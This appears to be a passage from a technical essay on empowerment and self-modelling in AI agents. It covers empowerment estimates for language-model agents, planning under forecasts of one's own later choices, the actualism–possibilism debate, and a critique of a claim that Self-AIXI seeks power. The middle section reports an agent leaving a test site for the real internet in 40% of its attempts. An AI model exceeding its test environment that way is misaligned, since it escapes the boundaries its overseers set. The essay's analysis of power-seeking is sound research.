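ACRO, too, needs some unpredictability in the agent's behaviour to detect what the agent controls. With recordings of random behaviour, ACRO scored 82.9, while a version that saw only the current image scored 0.5. With expert recordings, the two scored 525.8 and 496.8, a difference well within the variation between runs. Islam and colleagues prove that under a fixed deterministic policy, the later image adds no information about the action, because the current image already determines it.

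### Measuring the influence of language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies these ideas to agents that read and write text. Its "effective empowerment" is the information that actions carry about later states under the agent's own policy, so it reflects predicted influence rather than the theoretical maximum. A network estimates it from records of behaviour without using the agent's goals or rewards.

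In a grid with movable boxes, agents that reasoned step by step before acting scored 0.19 bits. Without that reasoning, they scored 0.01 because they had lost the skill to use their control, even though the grid offered the same moves. An expert with one settled goal could also score close to zero, because its actions would vary little. Song and colleagues partly avoid this ambiguity by giving the agents many random goals, which makes a skilled agent's actions vary. They also calculated the theoretical maximum for simple games and found that agents fell further below it in grids with more boxes and puzzles with more disks.

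The measure tracked average reward closely in three of four areas of a web-browsing test. It also rose at some important moments. When one agent had to find a hidden username and password, entering valid details scored 0.268 bits and invalid ones −0.094. (True mutual information can't be negative on average, but the estimate can.)

Varied mistakes can inflate the score. On tasks in a copy of Reddit, one model left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its attempts, and scored well although it failed the tasks. In a customer-service test, smaller models invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages, so they scored higher than a more capable model. These scores were measured from outside, and the agents didn't use them to decide what they could control.

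### Later choices treated as luck

An agent can evaluate its present choice without forecasting it and still misjudge its control over later ones. Suppose starting a project costs 1 and finishing it pays 5, with no further cost. If the agent will finish with probability $p$, starting is worth

$$V(\text{start})=5p-1.$$

An agent that gives itself a 10% chance of finishing assigns starting a value of −0.5, so it never starts. A planner that also chooses its later actions expects to finish, so it assigns starting a value of 4. The first agent would start if its predicted chance of finishing, $p$, were above 0.2.

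Like Self-AIXI outside the room with two levers, the agent treats its own later choice as a chance event and never tests its forecast. Calculating empowerment over the first action alone doesn't help. If the agent forecasts a 10% chance that it will take the second step, taking the first raises the chance of the payment only from 0 to 0.1, and its empowerment over the payment is 0.05 bits. Its empowerment is 1 bit if the calculation covers both choices.

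The forecast is right if the agent always tries to finish and fails nine times out of ten, and starting is then worth −0.5. But a 10% completion rate could also mean that the agent tried in 11% of cases and succeeded in 90% of those. A planner that can decide to try should use the 90%, which makes starting worth 3.5. A self-model that predicts only whether projects get finished can't distinguish these cases, so the agent needs separate estimates of whether it will try and what happens if it does.

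### Actualism, possibilism and resolve

In other cases, an agent could finish but will choose not to. Philosophers discuss this using the case of Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. The best outcome would be for Procrastinate to accept and write the review. But Procrastinate will never write it after accepting, which is worse than declining and letting someone else write it. With the project's numbers, accepting and writing the review is worth 4, declining is worth 0, and accepting without writing it is worth −1.

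Actualists hold that what people would freely do later affects what they ought to do now, so Procrastinate should decline. Possibilists deny this and hold that Procrastinate should accept, because Procrastinate can both accept and write the review. Actualism seems to allow people's bad habits to excuse them from a duty, while under possibilism Procrastinate ought to accept even though accepting will lead to the worst result.

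Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, defend actualism, but their answer depends on which options are being compared. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) notes that they separate the choice of which options to compare from the question of how to evaluate them. Professor Procrastinate should decline if the options are only accepting and declining, but the best whole course of action is to accept and write the review.

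This distinction applies to planners. If an agent can fix its later action now, for example by handing it to a program that will carry it out, starting and finishing is a single option worth 4. If it can only start and must leave the rest to its later self, it needs to predict accurately what that self will do. *Probabilism* offers a third answer to the philosophical dispute, for cases where the future is still open. The formula $5p-1$ suits an agent in such a case, as long as $p$ reflects what the agent can still do to make finishing more likely. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.3 would change the value of starting from -0.5 to 0.5.

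Decision theorists ask a related question about agents whose preferences change. Suppose the agent now thinks finishing is worth the effort, but will find the effort too great when the time comes. Judged by its present preferences, three ways of choosing turn out as follows:

| Way of choosing | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Starts, expecting to finish, then stops | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Predicts that it would stop, so never starts | 0 |
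| Resolute | Starts and keeps to its plan | 4 |

A sophisticated agent treats its later choices as determined by its later preferences. If its preferences don't change, it predicts that it will finish the project, so it starts, as the resolute agent does. The 10% forecast in the original project doesn't come from sophisticated choice, because nothing in the agent's later preferences would make it stop.

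Resolution works only if the earlier plan still influences the later choice. Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, favours a third policy, wise choice. Like resolute choice, it lets earlier events affect what is rational later, so the agent doesn't have to judge the second step as if the project had begun there. An artificial agent's forecast of its later choice should therefore include any effect of making the plan. A self-model trained before the agent could commit itself to plans would leave out that effect.

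### Does Self-AIXI maximise empowerment?

As the lever example showed, Self-AIXI can undervalue a situation it would handle well. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, nevertheless argue that it maximises a form of empowerment and therefore tends to seek power. With $\pi^*$ for the optimal policy and $\zeta$ for the self-model, they write variational empowerment as

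$$\mathcal{E}=I(\text{actions};\text{later history})-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_t\,\|\,\zeta_t)\Big].$$

As the agent learns, they argue, its self-model approaches the optimal policy, the divergence falls to zero, and $\mathcal{E}$ reaches its maximum.

But the vanishing divergence term measures the gap between the self-model and the optimal policy, and closing that gap doesn't give the agent more options or influence. If the optimal policy always takes the \$10 and the self-model predicts this with certainty, the divergence and the information in the agent's actions are both zero, but the agent's empowerment is still 1 bit, as it was before learning.

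Hayashi and Takahashi's version of Self-AIXI also adds a penalty with weight $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to zero recovers the original agent. To calculate the penalty, the agent would need to know the optimal policy it is trying to learn. They give $\lambda$ as positive in the main text but negative in part of the appendix. With a positive $\lambda$, their formula favours actions that the optimal policy avoids.

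The paper contains no experiments, and a simple example contradicts its conclusion about seeking options. Suppose one room gives a reward of 1 per round and has a single exit, while another gives 0.9 and has eight exits to different places. An agent's empowerment over where it goes next is 0 bits in the first room and 3 bits in the second, but an agent that knows all this and cares only about reward chooses the first. Reward can still lead agents to acquire power when more options help them get more of it, but that argument is about the value of the options and doesn't depend on how accurate a self-model is.
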